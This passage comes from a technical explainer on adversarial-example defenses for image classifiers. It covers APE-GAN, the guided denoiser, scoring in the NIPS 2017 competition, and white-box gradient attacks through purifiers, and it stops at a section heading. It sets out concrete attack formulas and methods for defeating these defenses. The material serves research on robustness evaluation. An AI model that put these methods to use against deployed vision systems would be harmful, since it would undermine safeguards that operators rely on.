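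The attacked pictures in these comparisons seem to have been made by attacking the original classifiers, not the adversarially trained ones. If so, even the results for adversarial training alone are for transfer attacks. On MNIST, the adversarially trained classifier mislabeled only 2.5% of the C&W pictures, whereas a C&W attack on that classifier itself would nearly always have succeeded.

All of these error rates come from oblivious attacks, in which Shen and colleagues computed the perturbations without the generator and then ran the finished images through it. They did not study transfer attacks, arguing that transfer had so far appeared mostly on small datasets. They cited *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten detectors a few months earlier, partly by attacking the detector and classifier together. Shen and colleagues concluded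 from it that detection was unreliable, but did not try the same kind of attack on their own defense.

### The attack through the generator

Carlini and Wagner were studying MagNet and added APE-GAN because the two defenses were so similar. They used the code that Shen and colleagues had released, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain the failure.

The attack was their own existing one, with a single change. Wherever the old formula had the classifier's scores for the picture, Z(x'), the new one has its scores for the cleaned picture, Z(G(x')):

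$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(G(x'))_i - Z(G(x'))_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The first term still measures the distance between the original and the picture the attacker submits, before cleaning. The attacker lowers the second term by passing the gradient back through both the classifier and the generator. This adds little computation because the generator has only four layers on these datasets.

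For each of the first 1,000 test pictures, Carlini and Wagner picked a wrong label at random and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. They succeeded every time, with and without APE-GAN.

| Dataset | Mean L2 distance without APE-GAN | Mean L2 distance with APE-GAN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

When Shen and colleagues ran the C&W attack on the classifier alone, the error rate with APE-GAN was 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10. Attacking through the generator raised both to 100%. The distance between the original and adversarial images is a better measure of what the defense achieved. On MNIST, APE-GAN increased the distance the attack needed by 6%. The increase on CIFAR-10 was proportionally larger, but the original distance was very small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the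 new distance of 0.72 is a change of about 3 levels out of 255 per value, up from 2, and a person would be unlikely to notice either change.

Carlini and Wagner remark that the three defenses in their paper, despite their differences, each produced an increase of about 30%. For APE-GAN, 30% is a loose average of two very different figures.

### Why the generator failed

An attack through a pipeline of purifier and classifier can succeed in more than one way. The purifier might return an image very close to the original, with a small leftover perturbation that fools the classifier. Or it might return an image further from the original than the one it received.

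Carlini and Wagner found that the attacked pictures lay 4.3 from their originals on average, and the cleaned pictures lay 5.8 away. The generator had moved the pictures farther from the originals, so the attack had fooled the generator as well as the classifier behind it. In the paper's examples, faint lines in the attacked pictures come out darker after cleaning.

The paper does not specify which dataset the 4.3 and 5.8 come from or how the distance was measured, and 4.3 matches neither the 2.17 for MNIST nor the 0.72 for CIFAR-10. It also gives no figure for how far the generator moves a clean picture, so some of the 5.8 could be ordinary blur that would appear without any attack. The darkened lines are better evidence on this point, because blur would make them fainter.

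APE-GAN's training makes such a failure easy to understand. An FGSM perturbation moves each of a digit's 784 pixels up or down, which allows 2^784 combinations. Against a fixed classifier, FGSM always produces the same one for a given digit. The generator learned to undo that combination, but its loss did not constrain how it handled any other. The discriminator did not help, because it was also trained only on originals and cleaned FGSM pictures, and it plays no part once training ends. The C&W attack could therefore search for a small change that the generator handled badly. On this account, neither more FGSM training pictures nor a better discriminator would have helped much.

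Carlini and Wagner ended by advising researchers to attack their complete defense, with full knowledge of it, before claiming robustness. Researchers who rely on secret weights should at least train a copy of the defense and attack that, as Carlini and Wagner had done with MagNet.

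## The high-level representation guided denoiser

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder and APE-GAN both learned to return images whose pixels were close to those of the clean originals. In December 2017, a month after Carlini and Wagner published their attack on APE-GAN, Liao and colleagues reported that pixel closeness could be a poor guide to whether a purifier works. They had trained two denoisers, a plain autoencoder and a U-net (a design that keeps more detail), to minimize pixel error on ImageNet photographs. The U-net removed more of the noise. But when attacks of size 4/255 targeted Inception v3, the classifier that received the denoised images, it correctly labeled only 20.0% of the U-net's images, compared with 51.4% of the autoencoder's.

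Liao et al. found that a U-net trained to restore the pixels of the clean image was a weak defense. They attributed this to error amplification, in which the little noise the U-net left behind grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. They kept the U-net but trained it to restore the classifier's internal responses to the clean image instead. The resulting high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) won the NIPS 2017 defense competition.

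### Two denoisers trained on pixels

An autoencoder with a narrow middle was enough for the digit images Gu and Rigazio used, but photographs have far more fine detail, which the narrow middle can lose. The U-net adds side connections that carry this detail around the narrow part. Its name and layout come from a 2015 network for biomedical images.

The picture first goes through 14 convolutional layers in five blocks, and four of those blocks halve its width and height. Four more blocks, with 11 layers in all, then build the resolution up again. Each of them enlarges the coarse grid it receives, joins it to the grid of matching size from the way down, and processes the two together. The final layer outputs an estimate of the perturbation, d̂, which the program subtracts from the attacked picture x*:

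$$D(x^{*}) = x^{*} - \hat{d}$$

If the network outputs zeros, the image is unchanged, whereas the autoencoder must reconstruct the whole image even when it is clean. The table compares the two, with distance measured as the mean absolute difference from the clean original and transfer attacks generated using Inception v4.

| Pictures | Distance, no purifier | Distance, autoencoder | Distance, U-net | Accuracy, no purifier | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, U-net |
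|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0150 | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Attacks on Inception v3, 4/255 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Attacks on Inception v3, 16/255 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |
| Transfer attacks, 4/255 | 0.0176 | 0.0360 | 0.0140 | 61.2% | 55.9% | 67.5% |
| Transfer attacks, 16/255 | 0.0451 | 0.0369 | 0.0181 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 55.7% |

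The distance between the autoencoder's output and the original images hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all of it must come from the autoencoder's own blurring. At 4/255, its output was twice as far from the originals as the attacked images were, but it still more than tripled the accuracy.

The results in the supplement make the U-net's failure look stranger. For each Inception v3 row, Liao and colleagues averaged the results of two attacks, FGSM and a four-step version of it. Against FGSM at 16/255, the U-net cut the distance by 74%, from 0.0613 to 0.0159, but accuracy still fell from 23.9% to 21.8%. Against the four-step attack at 4/255, accuracy rose only from 7.4% to 8.9%. This is probably partly because a small attack on Inception v3 does as much damage as a large one. With no purifier, its accuracy under FGSM was 21.6% at 4/255 and 23.9% at 16/255, so shrinking the perturbation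 to a quarter of its size does not improve accuracy. The denoiser has to remove the whole perturbation, or at least the part that matters to the classifier.

On transfer attacks the puzzle disappears. There the U-net beat the autoencoder at both sizes, as its lower pixel error would suggest.

### Error amplification

To find out what happened to the leftover noise, Liao and colleagues followed it through the classifier. Write f_l(x) for the output of layer l when the classifier receives the picture x. For an altered picture x_p, they defined the perturbation level at that layer as

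$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. If a layer's responses to the clean picture add up to 1,000 in absolute value and the altered picture changes them by 300 in total, E_l is 0.3. Dividing by the clean response puts layers of different sizes on a common scale.

Liao et al. computed E_l, the disturbance at layer l, for 30 photographs under the four-step attack at 16/255, for the same attacked photographs after the pixel-trained U-net had cleaned them, and for the clean originals with Gaussian noise added. The cleaned photographs began with a much smaller disturbance than the attacked ones, but it grew layer by layer. At the top of the network, it was close to that of the uncleaned attack and far above that of the Gaussian noise.

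Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, with n inputs and weights of average size m, helps to explain why an attack grows so much more than random noise. An attack that shifts each input by ε, matching the sign of its weight, moves the output by εmn. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the shifts cancel, and with weights of similar size the output typically moves by only about εm√n. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so √n is about 518 and the aligned shifts have about 500 times the effect of random ones. A denoiser that only halves the perturbation at every pixel leaves the remaining shifts aligned.

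The same reasoning suggests why the autoencoder did better. Its errors were large, but blur has no special alignment with the classifier's weights, and the network's narrow middle may have destroyed the attack's fine pattern along with the picture's detail. This explanation is an inference, because the published measurement of E_l does not include the autoencoder.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) also found that the distance between attacked pictures and their originals grew markedly with depth in an undefended classifier. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined individual feature maps, the grids of responses inside a network. For a photograph of a digital clock, the responses were concentrated on informative parts of the picture. After an attack changed the label to "space heater",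 responses also appeared in irrelevant regions. They warned that such noise is hard to compare between networks, because changing the design or training changes the size of all the responses. The measurement of E_l avoids this problem because all four sets of pictures went through one fixed classifier.

Xie and colleagues responded to error amplification differently, by building filters into the classifier to clean its feature maps and training the whole network on PGD attacks computed against it. In a white-box test with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 16/256, the filters raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7%, so most of the robustness evidently came from the training. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) also started from error amplification and trained a defense to remove noise from features near the top of the classifier.

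### A loss taken from the classifier

Liao and colleagues left both the classifier and the U-net's design alone and changed only what the U-net was trained to minimize. The pixel error gave way to

$$L = \lVert f_l(D(x^{*})) - f_l(x) \rVert$$

which is the total difference between the classifier's responses to the cleaned picture and to the clean original at a chosen layer l.

In a training step, the classifier processes the clean picture x, and the program records its responses at layer l. The U-net then cleans the attacked version x*, and the classifier processes the result. The program sums the differences between the two sets of responses and passes the gradient back through the classifier into the U-net, adjusting only the U-net's weights. Noise that the classifier ignores adds nothing to this sum, while noise that its layers would amplify adds a lot, even if it looks faint in the picture.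 This addresses Gu and Rigazio's objection to their own autoencoder, that it learned without any knowledge of the classification task.

The guided denoiser has three variants. The feature-guided denoiser compares responses at the highest convolutional layer, just before the classifier averages them over the picture and turns them into scores. The logits-guided denoiser compares the scores themselves, one per class, before the final layer converts them into probabilities. The features give the U-net more detailed guidance, but the logits are closer to the classifier's decision. Training either of these variants requires the classifier's weights and pairs of clean and attacked pictures, but no labels. Both learn to reproduce the classifier's response to the clean picture even when that response is wrong, so a perfect logits-guided denoiser would also reproduce all the mistakes the classifier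 makes on clean pictures.

The class-label-guided denoiser uses the classifier's own training loss, computed on the cleaned picture. This loss requires the correct label of every training picture but doesn't use the clean original. Unlike the other two, this denoiser can in principle learn to correct mistakes that the classifier makes without any attack.

All three require computing a gradient through both the classifier and the purifier. Extending that gradient to the input image gives a white-box attack, which Athalye and Carlini later used to defeat the defense. The released code, *Guided-Denoise* from the competition team TSAIL, includes separate training programs for the guided and pixel versions.

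### Training and test attacks

Liao and colleagues made their 210,000 training pictures by taking 30 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and attacking each one in seven ways. Three of the attacks used FGSM on a single classifier, which was Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 or a 50-layer ResNet. The other four attacked all three classifiers at once, using FGSM and its two-step, four-step and eight-step versions. They used another 10,000 photographs, attacked in the same seven ways, to pick the best version of each denoiser.

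The test images were 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, attacked at 4/255 and 16/255. One test set, which the paper calls "white-box", used FGSM on Inception v3 and the four-step attack on the three classifiers together. These attacks are oblivious, and both were among the seven used in training, so this set tests the denoiser on new photographs but not on new attacks. The transfer set used the same two methods on Inception v4, which had played no part in training. Neither set included the C&W attack.

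The standard of comparison came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which trained Inception v3 itself on ImageNet with half of each batch replaced by adversarial images. These images came alternately from attacks on the network in training and attacks on other networks whose weights stayed fixed. Tramèr and colleagues used the fixed networks to prevent a failure they had found in simpler adversarial training, in which a network learns to spoil the gradients that the attack relies on instead of learning to resist the attack. Training took 280 passes through ImageNet, more than the roughly 200 that Liao and colleagues gave in their comparison.

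### Accuracy on the two test sets

| Defense | Clean | Attacks on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v3, 16/255 | Transfer attacks, 4/255 | Transfer attacks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided U-net | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
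| Logits-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the loss raised the U-net's accuracy from 20.0% to 75.2% on the smaller attacks on Inception v3, within 1.5 points of the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean photographs. The logits-guided denoiser also left a disturbance (E_l) at the top layer that was close to that of random noise and far below that of the pixel-trained version. Liao and colleagues used the logits-guided version in most of their later experiments because it balanced accuracy on clean and attacked pictures well.

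The comparison with ensemble adversarial training used attacks computed on ordinary Inception v3. For the adversarially trained version these were transfer attacks, the kind that Tramèr and colleagues had designed their method to resist. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues recomputed the attacks using the adversarially trained network itself. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 71.4% and 61.7%, than under the attacks from ordinary Inception v3. Attacking a network directly ought to lower its accuracy more, so this result suggests that the gradients were still misleading. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same pattern with single-step attacks. They also reported that ensemble adversarial training did not withstand multi-step attacks on the network's own weights, with error rates like those of an earlier model that mislabeled 58% of pictures after two steps at 16/256. Putting a logits-guided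 denoiser in front of the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy to 75.0% and 72.5%, not much higher than ordinary Inception v3 reached with the same kind of denoiser.

The gap is narrower in a harder transfer test, in which Liao and colleagues attacked five classifiers at once, among them Inception v4, a 152-layer ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. Under single-step FGSM at 16/255, the logits-guided denoiser kept accuracy at 70.5%, against 50.2% for ensemble adversarial training. Under the eight-step attack, it led by 69.2% to 67.6% at 4/255, and the two were level at 16/255, with 59.4% and 59.3%. The denoiser won by a large margin only under FGSM, although the supplement applies the phrase "by a large margin" to the whole comparison.

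In 2025, Chattopadhyay and colleagues still described the guided denoiser as a defense against both white-box and black-box attacks. The experiments support the white-box claim only for oblivious attacks.

### Other classifiers and unseen classes

The denoiser trained around Inception v3 protected ResNet on the transfer set too. At 16/255, it raised ResNet's accuracy from 48.6% to 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for a denoiser trained around ResNet. It lowered ResNet's accuracy on clean photographs by about one percentage point, while the denoiser trained around ResNet lowered it by almost nothing.

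Liao and colleagues also tested whether the denoiser would work on classes of objects it had not been trained on. They trained one on 750 of the ImageNet classes, with 40 photographs from each, and tested it on the other 250. The classifier had been trained on all 1,000. Accuracy under the attacks on Inception v3 was 73.9% at 4/255 and 65.7% at 16/255, compared with about 15% with no defense. Under transfer attacks it was 74.8% and 72.2%. The denoiser trained on every class scored nearly the same, except under the attacks on Inception v3 at 16/255, where it scored 3.5 points higher. The denoiser seems to learn mainly what the attacks look like, which varies little with the subject of the photograph.

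An experiment in the supplement shows a limit to this. Liao and colleagues had one logits-guided denoiser for ordinary Inception v3 and another for the adversarially trained version. They expected the average of the two cleaned pictures to be a better estimate of the clean original. They fed this average to both classifiers and averaged the scores. Compared with using the first denoiser alone, accuracy rose by one to two points on transfer attacks. On the attacks on Inception v3, it fell from 75.6% to 70.6% at 4/255 and from 71.3% to 67.6% at 16/255. Matching each classifier with its own denoiser worked best of all the combinations, at 77.4% and 73.4%. A likely reason for the drop is that those attacks hardly disturb the adversarially trained network, so the loss did little to train the second denoiser to remove the parts that harm ordinary Inception v3. A guided denoiser can therefore serve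 another classifier if the same perturbations disrupt both.

### Adding noise to remove an attack

The logits-guided denoiser protected the classifier best, but the measurement of E_l also showed, unexpectedly, that it added noise at the pixel level. Its output images were farther from the clean originals than the attacked images had been.

To see what kind of noise this was, Liao and colleagues compared the true perturbation, d = x* − x, with the amount the denoiser subtracted, d̂, at each pixel of the same 30 photographs. They then fitted the line d̂ = kd. A perfect denoiser would have k = 1 and no scatter around the line. The pixel-trained U-net had a slope below 1, so it removed only part of the attack. The logits-guided denoiser had a slope above 1 and a great deal of scatter.

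Writing s for the scatter, the cleaned picture is

$$D(x^{*}) = x + (1-k)\,d + s$$

With k = 0.5, half of the attack remains. With k = 1.2, for example, the cleaned picture contains −0.2d, a faint reversed copy of the attack. An attack pushes the classifier away from the correct label, so over small distances its reverse should push the classifier toward that label. To that extent, the denoiser also adds a helpful perturbation to the picture. Liao and colleagues suggested that it cleans pictures in "a relatively aggressive way", and the 2018 version of their paper calls it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

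The guided loss allows this because it contains no pixel term. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, but there are only 1,000 logits. To a first approximation, the image can change in at least 267,203 independent directions without moving any logit, and the denoiser can add noise in all of them without increasing the loss. In the directions that do affect the logits, the loss requires only that the combined effect of (1 − k)d and s be about zero. Overcorrecting for the attack can therefore offset other errors the denoiser introduces.

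Liao and colleagues tested how much of the improvement comes from the steeper slope by doubling the pixel-trained U-net's output, which brought its slope close to 1. At 16/255, accuracy on the attacks on Inception v3 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, about two-thirds of the way to the logits-guided denoiser's 69.2%. At 4/255 it rose from 20.0% to 40.7%, a little over a third of the way to 75.2%. Clean accuracy dropped to 73.7%. The U-net therefore did poorly in large part because it removed too little, but also because what it removed matched the perturbation poorly. The experiment did not test whether the guided denoiser's overshoot itself helps. That would require scaling its output down to a slope of 1 and checking whether accuracy falls.

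The logits-guided denoiser's loss penalizes any departure from the classifier's response to the clean image, even one that makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. On clean photographs, this denoiser lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The class-label-guided version's loss instead keeps falling as the score for the correct label rises further above the others. With this version, the classifier correctly labeled 75.8% of photographs attacked at 4/255 but only 74.9% of clean ones. One possible reason is that the denoiser was trained only on attacked photographs, so clean ones differed slightly from its training data.

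The perturbation may also have revealed the correct label. FGSM computes its step from a particular label, and earlier researchers had found that a network can sometimes infer that label from the resulting pattern, which they called label leaking. Liao and colleagues recommended using the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, but for Inception v3 on clean photographs the two are the same more than three-quarters of the time. A denoiser that had learned to infer the label from the pattern would do well on attacks like those in its training set, but this would not help against an attacker who used a different pattern. No published experiment on the guided denoiser separates these explanations.

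Later researchers built a defense on helpful perturbations alone. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) put a layer in front of the classifier that changes each picture to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. The layer needs no training, but if an attack has already changed the label, it strengthens the wrong one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested the layer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in front of a classifier with a robust accuracy of 66.6%. The designers had reported 79.2% with the layer in place. An attack that uses only the predicted labels, and so does not depend on gradients, brought the figure back to exactly 66.6%.

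The guided denoiser does more than that layer, because it learned from training pairs to turn wrong labels back into right ones. But the changes it makes depend on the image it receives, which an attacker controls. Because the denoiser can shift the classifier's scores with faint changes, it can also shift them the wrong way.

The name "denoiser" is misleading. An ordinary photo denoiser returns a picture closer to the original, which a person can look at or pass to any other program. By pixel error, the natural measure for a denoiser, the guided version's output is usually farther from the original than the attacked picture was. It is closer only in how a particular classifier, or others with similar weaknesses, responds to it.

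## What the NIPS 2017 defense competition measured

A set of four guided denoisers won the defense track of a competition that Google Brain organized for the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning (now called NeurIPS). The winning entry labeled an average of 95.3% of the attacked images correctly across attacks from all the competing teams, but only 11.8% under the most damaging attack. The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, ranked the entries by the average and calculated the worst-case scores only after the competition.

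### Attacks written without seeing the defenses

Researchers who propose a defense usually choose the attacks that test it, so the organizers of the NIPS 2017 competition wanted attacks from people with a reason to win. From July to October 1, 2017, teams submitted attacks, which altered images, or defenses, which classified them, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. The final round had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks (which try to cause any wrong label), and 65 targeted attacks (which try to cause a particular one).

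The attackers could not inspect the defenses or send them test images, so they relied on transfer attacks. Each attack program received only the images, the perturbation budget and, for targeted attacks, the label to aim for. It had 500 seconds to alter each batch of 100 images. The organizers randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and clipped any change that exceeded it.

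The final test used 5,000 secret photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset. Teams had another 1,000 for development. The organizers labeled the photographs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand, so the set probably consists mostly of pictures that ordinary classifiers get right. This would explain how a defense could score 95% under attack when undefended Inception v3 scores only 76.7% on clean photographs from the ImageNet validation set. The competition scores are not comparable with the accuracies in Liao and colleagues' other experiments.

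The secrecy also left part of many defenses exposed. Several leading attack teams computed their perturbations on much the same public classifiers, including the organizers' strongest baseline, an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Many defenders used that network too, so an attacker facing one of their defenses often had the right classifier and lacked only what the defender had added in front of it.

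### The winning entry

The winning team, TSAIL from Tsinghua University, included Liao and several coauthors of the guided denoiser paper. The team used the feature-guided version, which learns to restore the responses of the classifier's highest convolutional layer. They trained one denoiser for each of four classifiers: ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101, and adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. Each classifier processed the image cleaned by its own denoiser, and the program averaged the four sets of logits and returned the class with the highest score.

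The training set contained 210,000 images, made up of 14 versions of each of 15,000 photographs. Twelve versions were attacks using FGSM or multi-step variants of it, computed on one to eight classifiers. Three of these 12 tried a list of attacks in order of strength and stopped at the first one that fooled every classifier in the group. The other two versions were the clean photograph and the photograph with random noise of plus or minus 16 at each pixel, although the paper describes all 14 as attacks at ε = 16.

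TSAIL also won both attack tracks. An ordinary multi-step attack follows only the latest gradient, and it often ends with a perturbation that fools the classifier it was computed on but few others. TSAIL's attack accumulated the gradients from all its steps:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{t}, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

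The division scales each new gradient to the same total size, so no single step dominates. TSAIL set μ to 1, which gives old gradients as much weight as new ones, and took ten steps against eight classifiers at once. The untargeted version fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organizers' FGSM baseline. The eight classifiers were almost the same as the eight used to make TSAIL's training images, so the team had trained its denoisers on attacks much like its own.

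Simpler defenses came close to the winner, TSAIL. The baseline Inception-ResNet v2 scored 77.3% with no preprocessing. The second-placed team used the same network but randomly resized and padded each image before classification, averaging the results over 30 versions. This took no further training and scored 92.4%. The fourth-placed team put a median filter, a standard way of smoothing photographs, in front of several adversarially trained classifiers and scored 91.2%. TSAIL made 39% fewer errors than the second-placed team and ran more than twice as fast. But it did not enter its four classifiers without their denoisers, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the denoisers and how much from combining four good classifiers.

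### The average and the worst case

A defense earned one point for every attacked image it labeled correctly. Write h for the complete defense, A for the set of attacks that counted, N for the 5,000 images and y_k for the correct label of image I_k. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The score was

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[h(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

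TSAIL earned 691,044 points, which gave it a score of 0.953164. Dividing the points by the score gives 725,000 trials, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. The teams submitted 156 attacks, but the organizers left out any that crashed or ran out of time on some images, which presumably explains the missing 11.

The worst-case score takes the minimum over attacks in place of the average:

$$\text{worst}(h) = \min_{a \in A} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[h(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

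The organizers published both scores for the top five defenses, their best baseline and the defense with the highest worst-case score.

| Rank | Team | Average over attacks | Accuracy under the worst attack | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
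| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

TSAIL's entry labeled 592 of the 5,000 images correctly against the attack that fooled it most often, while the 24th-ranked entry labeled 2,679 correctly in its own worst case. If the organizers had ranked defenses by worst-case accuracy, TSAIL would have finished fifth at best.

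A smaller, hypothetical competition with 20 attacks shows how the two rankings can differ so much. One defense labels 99% of images correctly under 19 of the attacks and 12% under the last, for an average of 94.7%. A second defense labels 89% correctly under the same 19 attacks and 54% under the last, for an average of 87.3%. The first defense has the higher average by more than seven points, but an attacker who uses the last attack fools it on 88% of images and the second defense on only 46%.

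With 145 attacks, each one affects the average even less. TSAIL's entry made 33,956 errors in total, 4,408 of them (13%) under the worst attack. Leaving out that attack would raise the entry's average accuracy only from 95.3% to 95.9%. At most seven attacks, including the worst, can have caused 4,408 errors each, because eight would exceed the total.

Many of the other attacks were weak. The FGSM baseline ranked 44th in the untargeted track, so about half of the 91 entries did worse than this single-step attack. Targeted attacks made up two-fifths of all submissions, and the organizers describe them as much weaker than untargeted ones. Even the best targeted attack produced the target label only 40.2% of the time. A defense's average score therefore depended partly on which attacks were entered, and more weak attacks would have raised most of the scores.

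Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, objected to judging defenses by how they do against a long list of attacks, because an attacker would choose the most effective attack rather than a random one. Goodfellow, who had helped organize the competition, argued that even the worst-case score can be too generous, since an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. If one attack fools a defense only on the first of two images and another only on the second, the worst-case score is 50%, but together they fool it on both. The stricter measure counts an image only if the defense labels it correctly under every attack:

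$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \big[h(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

This figure cannot exceed the worst-case score, so for TSAIL it was at most 11.8%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same measure, but note that the two figures are often close in practice.

One argument for averaging over attacks is that the competition's attackers could not have known which attack would work best on a given defense. Choosing the best attack for each image requires trying several and seeing the results, which Goodfellow acknowledged is not always possible. The average is a suitable measure for an attacker who gets a single blind attempt, but a poor one if the attacker can test images on the defense or a copy of it.

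### Retests and later transfer attacks

While testing their feature-denoising network, Xie and colleagues ran TSAIL's defense against the five best untargeted attacks of 2017. They counted an image as correct only if every attack failed, and TSAIL's accuracy was 0.04%. This result is not directly comparable with the 11.8%, because Xie and colleagues had doubled the largest perturbation budget from 16 to 32, which the denoisers had not trained on. But the larger budget alone does not explain the failure, since Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-152, without feature denoising, had also trained at 16 and reached 43.1% in the same test.

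Two of the five attacks were the most damaging, and accuracy without them was 13.4%. They were the fifth-placed entry and the fourth-placed one, which came from the company Preferred Networks. Akiba explains in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that the Preferred Networks team trained a network to turn a clean image directly into an adversarial one, instead of following the gradient step by step. The network learned to flatten fine textures, such as a panda's fur, and to add patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces, and many classifiers then labeled the images "jigsaw puzzle". TSAIL's training set contained no images made this way. Liao and colleagues suggested that adding attacks from trained networks would probably improve the denoiser.

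A similar competition in 2018 adopted the rule that every attack must fail, again with a budget of 32. An entry based on Xie and colleagues' network won with 50.6% against 48 attacks. The second and third entries scored 40.8% and 8.6%.

Transfer attacks also improved after 2017. The second-placed defense team turned its own idea into an attack, randomly resizing and padding the image at each gradient step so that the perturbation would depend less on one classifier. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that this attack fooled a group of top 2017 defenses and official baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack. The attack in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) fooled six defenses, including the top three from 2017, 90.3% of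 the time on average, without access to any of them. That average implies that it fooled the guided denoiser on at least 41% of images, even if it fooled the other five defenses on every image. The attack in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) also averaged more than 90%, against nine defenses that included the 2017 top three.

The win therefore showed that guided denoisers, combined with strong classifiers, performed very well on average against the transfer attacks of 2017. This was a harder test than most purifiers had faced, because other people had written the attacks, but no attack was designed for this particular defense. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), which Kurakin coauthored, calls defending against general transfer attacks "much simpler than becoming robust against model-specific attacks".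 It reports on another competition, held in 2018, that let attackers send each defense up to 1,000 test images for every picture they attacked.

Kurakin and colleagues were also cautious about their results. They thought practical systems might reach a reasonable level of robustness against attackers without access to the model. But they took the low worst-case scores as a sign that a defense with a high average score "could be fooled if adversary will be able to find" the right images. They also warned that defenses based on preprocessing and denoising, the group in which they placed the winner, "have been shown to fail in the white box case". TSAIL released its code and trained weights, giving attackers the white-box access they lacked in the competition.

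## White-box attacks through the denoiser in 2018

In early 2018, two groups of researchers attacked the guided denoiser and its classifier as a single network, a test the competition had left out. Both groups used existing kinds of attack. Accuracy fell to 0% in both tests, with perturbation budgets of 2/255 in one and 4/255 in the other, even though Liao and colleagues had trained the denoiser on perturbations of up to 16/255.

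### The gradient through the pipeline

With a purifier in place, a change to the input x first alters the cleaned picture z = D(x), and the change in z then alters the loss. The chain rule of calculus combines the two steps:

$$\nabla_x J(D(x), y) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z J(z, y)\Big|_{z = D(x)}$$

The first factor is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each output value is to each input value, with its rows and columns swapped. The last factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, computed at the cleaned picture. For each input value, the product adds up the effects on all the output values, weighted by how much each output value affects the classifier.

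For a picture sized for Inception v3, this table would have about 72 billion entries. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, avoids writing out the table by computing the product directly, working backward through the layers to the picture.

The guided denoiser estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, so D(x) = x − r(x), where r(x) is the estimate. Its Jacobian is therefore I, the identity matrix, minus the Jacobian of r. Write g for the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture. The attacker's gradient is then

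$$g - \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} g$$

The first term passes through the denoiser unchanged, along the direct connection from input to output. The second accounts for the part of a change to the input that the denoiser would subtract. An oblivious attacker wrongly computes the gradient at x instead of D(x) and leaves out the second term.

Training teaches r to cancel the perturbations in the training set. It does not specifically train the two terms to cancel in other directions, and an attacker with the full gradient can find directions where they don't.

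### An example with three pixels

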